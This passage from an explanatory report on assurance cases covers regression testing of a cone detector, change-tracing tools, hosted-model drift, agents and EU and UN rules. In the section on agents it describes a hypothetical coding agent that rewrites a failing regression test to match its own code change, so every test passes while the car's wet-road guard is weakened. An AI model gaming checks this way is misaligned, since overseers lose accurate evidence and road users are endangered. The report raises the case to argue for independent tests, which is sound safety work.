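Version 4.2 fails again on wet nights and version 4.3 passes, so the repair worked. The average over all approaches also rises by 0.2 percentage points. But the detector must reach 95% in *each* condition, and the claim that it does so for half-hidden cones in daytime is now false. Perhaps training on the new images made the detector rely on the cones' reflective bands, which shine in headlights but which barriers often cover. If the team had tested only on wet nights, it would have released this version as an improvement.

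The team should keep version 4.2 in the cars for now. The new weakness would affect twice as many approaches as the old one, and the guard reacts to wet roads but not to half-hidden cones. The team could use version 4.2 by day and version 4.3 by night, but the switch between them would be a new component with its own ways of failing, and the team would have to test both versions at dusk.

So the team retrains the detector with more half-hidden cones and gets version 4.4. The team can't combine version 4.3's good night result with version 4.2's good day result, because neither result is from the new detector. Version 4.4 has to pass both tests, and the team permanently adds half-hidden cones by day to the regression tests.

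The team also needs a new bound on the overall failure rate, as it does after any retraining. This bound comes from about 3,000 fresh approaches, which now include wet nights. If version 4.4 passes those too, the team can reissue the case with the wider domain.

### Tools for tracing changes

People can trace a change through six entries by hand, but Viger says that an assurance case can contain thousands of connected items and that a small change to a system may affect distant parts of the case. Several researchers have built or tried software to help, and have shown that it can do parts of the job. The publications cited here don't measure whether it saves a team time or stops it from overlooking outdated evidence.

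Abeywickrama and colleagues built part of their framework for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one level and stops at a higher one. The program PRISM uses a mathematical model of the robot to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that it enters a forbidden area. Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties to check, a plug-in reruns PRISM and regenerates the matching part of the GSN argument.

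This avoids copying errors, but the engineers still manually add the labels that identify deferred evidence and link claims to monitors. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave automatic impact analysis and learned components for future work. Their demonstration therefore covers regenerating an argument from new results, but not the full procedure for handling a change.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) ties each result to a cryptographic hash of the file it describes. A hash is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, so a result for version 4.2 can't be applied to version 4.3 unnoticed. When a part changes, the software follows the recorded links forward and rechecks only what depends on that part, so it misses any dependency that nobody recorded.

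Zhao's example is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. It starts with 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate, and its developers add 2,000 rated 80%. The software calculates the new accuracy without another test:

> (8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

This may be right for the documents, but users don't consult them at random. If half of all questions lead to the new documents, what the chatbot looks up is only 87.5% accurate on average. The calculation is a useful sign that quality has probably fallen, but the developers still need to test the answers.

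Later in the example, the share of wrong answers in live use rises from 2% to 5%. The software alerts the engineers above 3% and restores the previous release above 4%. But Zhao suggests that the errors rose because users started asking about topics the documents cover poorly. The previous release would get the same questions and might do no better. Rolling back works when the new release caused the problem, so the team should compare the two releases on current questions. Zhao presents the example as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show that the method prevents failures.

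Viger's team gave language models a description of a change and asked which parts of an assurance case it affects. A model can work from the wording, so nobody has to maintain links or stick to fixed terms. In a preliminary evaluation, models were effective for tightly constrained changes, such as replacing one argument pattern with another throughout a case. Such changes are much easier to assess than the effects of retraining a detector.

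Mistakes are also more dangerous here than when a model writes defeaters, because if the model misses an affected claim, the expired evidence continues to support it. A model that finds each affected claim 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of finding all of 20 such claims, if its misses are independent. For now, it is better to use a language model to add claims to the list that engineers get from their links than to remove claims from it.

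### When somebody else changes the model

Suppose the cone team uses a language model hosted by an outside provider to sort complaints from the public, so that engineers quickly see the ones about cones. The provider may retrain the model, change its hidden instructions or send some requests to a cheaper model, all without changing the name the customer sees. If the changed model starts to file near misses with cones under "traffic delays", the engineers will see fewer of these complaints and may conclude that the detector has improved.

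The record's version field doesn't solve this, because the team can enter only what the provider discloses. If the provider offers a fixed, dated version, the team should use it and treat a move to the next one like retraining. It should also find out when the provider will withdraw the old version, so it can test the replacement beforehand.

Otherwise, the team can send the service the same 200 complaints every day and compare the answers, after first learning how much they vary when nothing has changed. If a change affects 1% of complaints, the set has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, but only an 18% chance if the change affects 0.1%. Identical answers therefore don't prove that the model is the same, and somebody should still read a random sample of the complaints that the model files elsewhere.

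Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, change even more often. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists changes to the model, prompts, tools, software dependencies and configuration among those that can invalidate earlier evidence. If an agent has ten such parts and each changes about once a month, something changes every three days on average. If a full set of tests takes a week, the agent will usually have changed before the tests finish.

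One solution is to collect the changes into a monthly release. If some can't wait, the team can limit what the agent may do until testing is up to date. Dykstra similarly suggests narrowing an agent's authority as the evidence for it decreases. For example, a coding agent might still propose code changes but need a person to approve them.

A coding agent can also alter the evidence about its own work. Suppose one maintains the wet-road guard's software. It raises the amount of water needed to trigger the guard, an old test fails, and the agent rewrites the test to match the new code. Every test then passes, but the car no longer slows on a thin film of water. Dykstra therefore wants regression tests that the agent didn't write and can't modify, and wants other people or systems to control the logs and approval rules. A second model with the same prompts, tools and data isn't an independent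 check.

Dykstra also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time the system takes after a change to flag evidence that no longer applies. If that takes three days and the agent performs 200 actions a day, it performs 600 actions on expired evidence. An auditor can measure the delay by changing a prompt or a tool's permissions and timing how long the record takes to flag the affected claims. Dykstra reports no such measurements, but a team could set up this test in an afternoon.

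### What the rules require in December 2026

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Providers must systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the act. They must base this monitoring on a plan included in the system's technical documentation.

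This duty has little practical effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the postponed rules include the definition of a high-risk system, so Article 72 appears to cover nothing until they apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

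Changes to a system can also determine whether the act applies. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The amended article doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. A company could therefore have a reason to postpone a useful repair or describe it as minor. This makes an accurate record of changes more important.

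The monitoring duty in Article 72 would not apply to the cone detector even in 2028, because cars are in a group of products to which only a few articles of the act apply, and Article 72 isn't one of them.

When a high-risk system uses another company's model, the act requires the two companies to have a written agreement specifying the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply. The act doesn't expressly require notice of every change to the model, so the provider should ask for that in the agreement.

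Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories write a report for each model that poses systemic risks, such as helping someone to make biological weapons. In it, they justify accepting those risks and describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that something such as further training, new tools or a serious incident has seriously undermined the justification. If they change the model deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

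The act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. Signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The reports go to the AI Office, so a customer may still not learn that a hosted model has changed.

Neither Article 72 nor the code requires an assurance case. The code comes closer, because its reports must include a justification and the conditions that would defeat it, but signatories don't have to link each claim to its evidence. A monitoring plan under Article 72 could consist of error rates without an argument about what they mean for safety.

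Rules for automated cars go further. A UN body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document a safety case and to monitor and report on their cars after deployment. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as a framework for signatory countries to use in their own regulation. A manufacturer in a country that adopts it would need both a safety case and road data that could contradict it.
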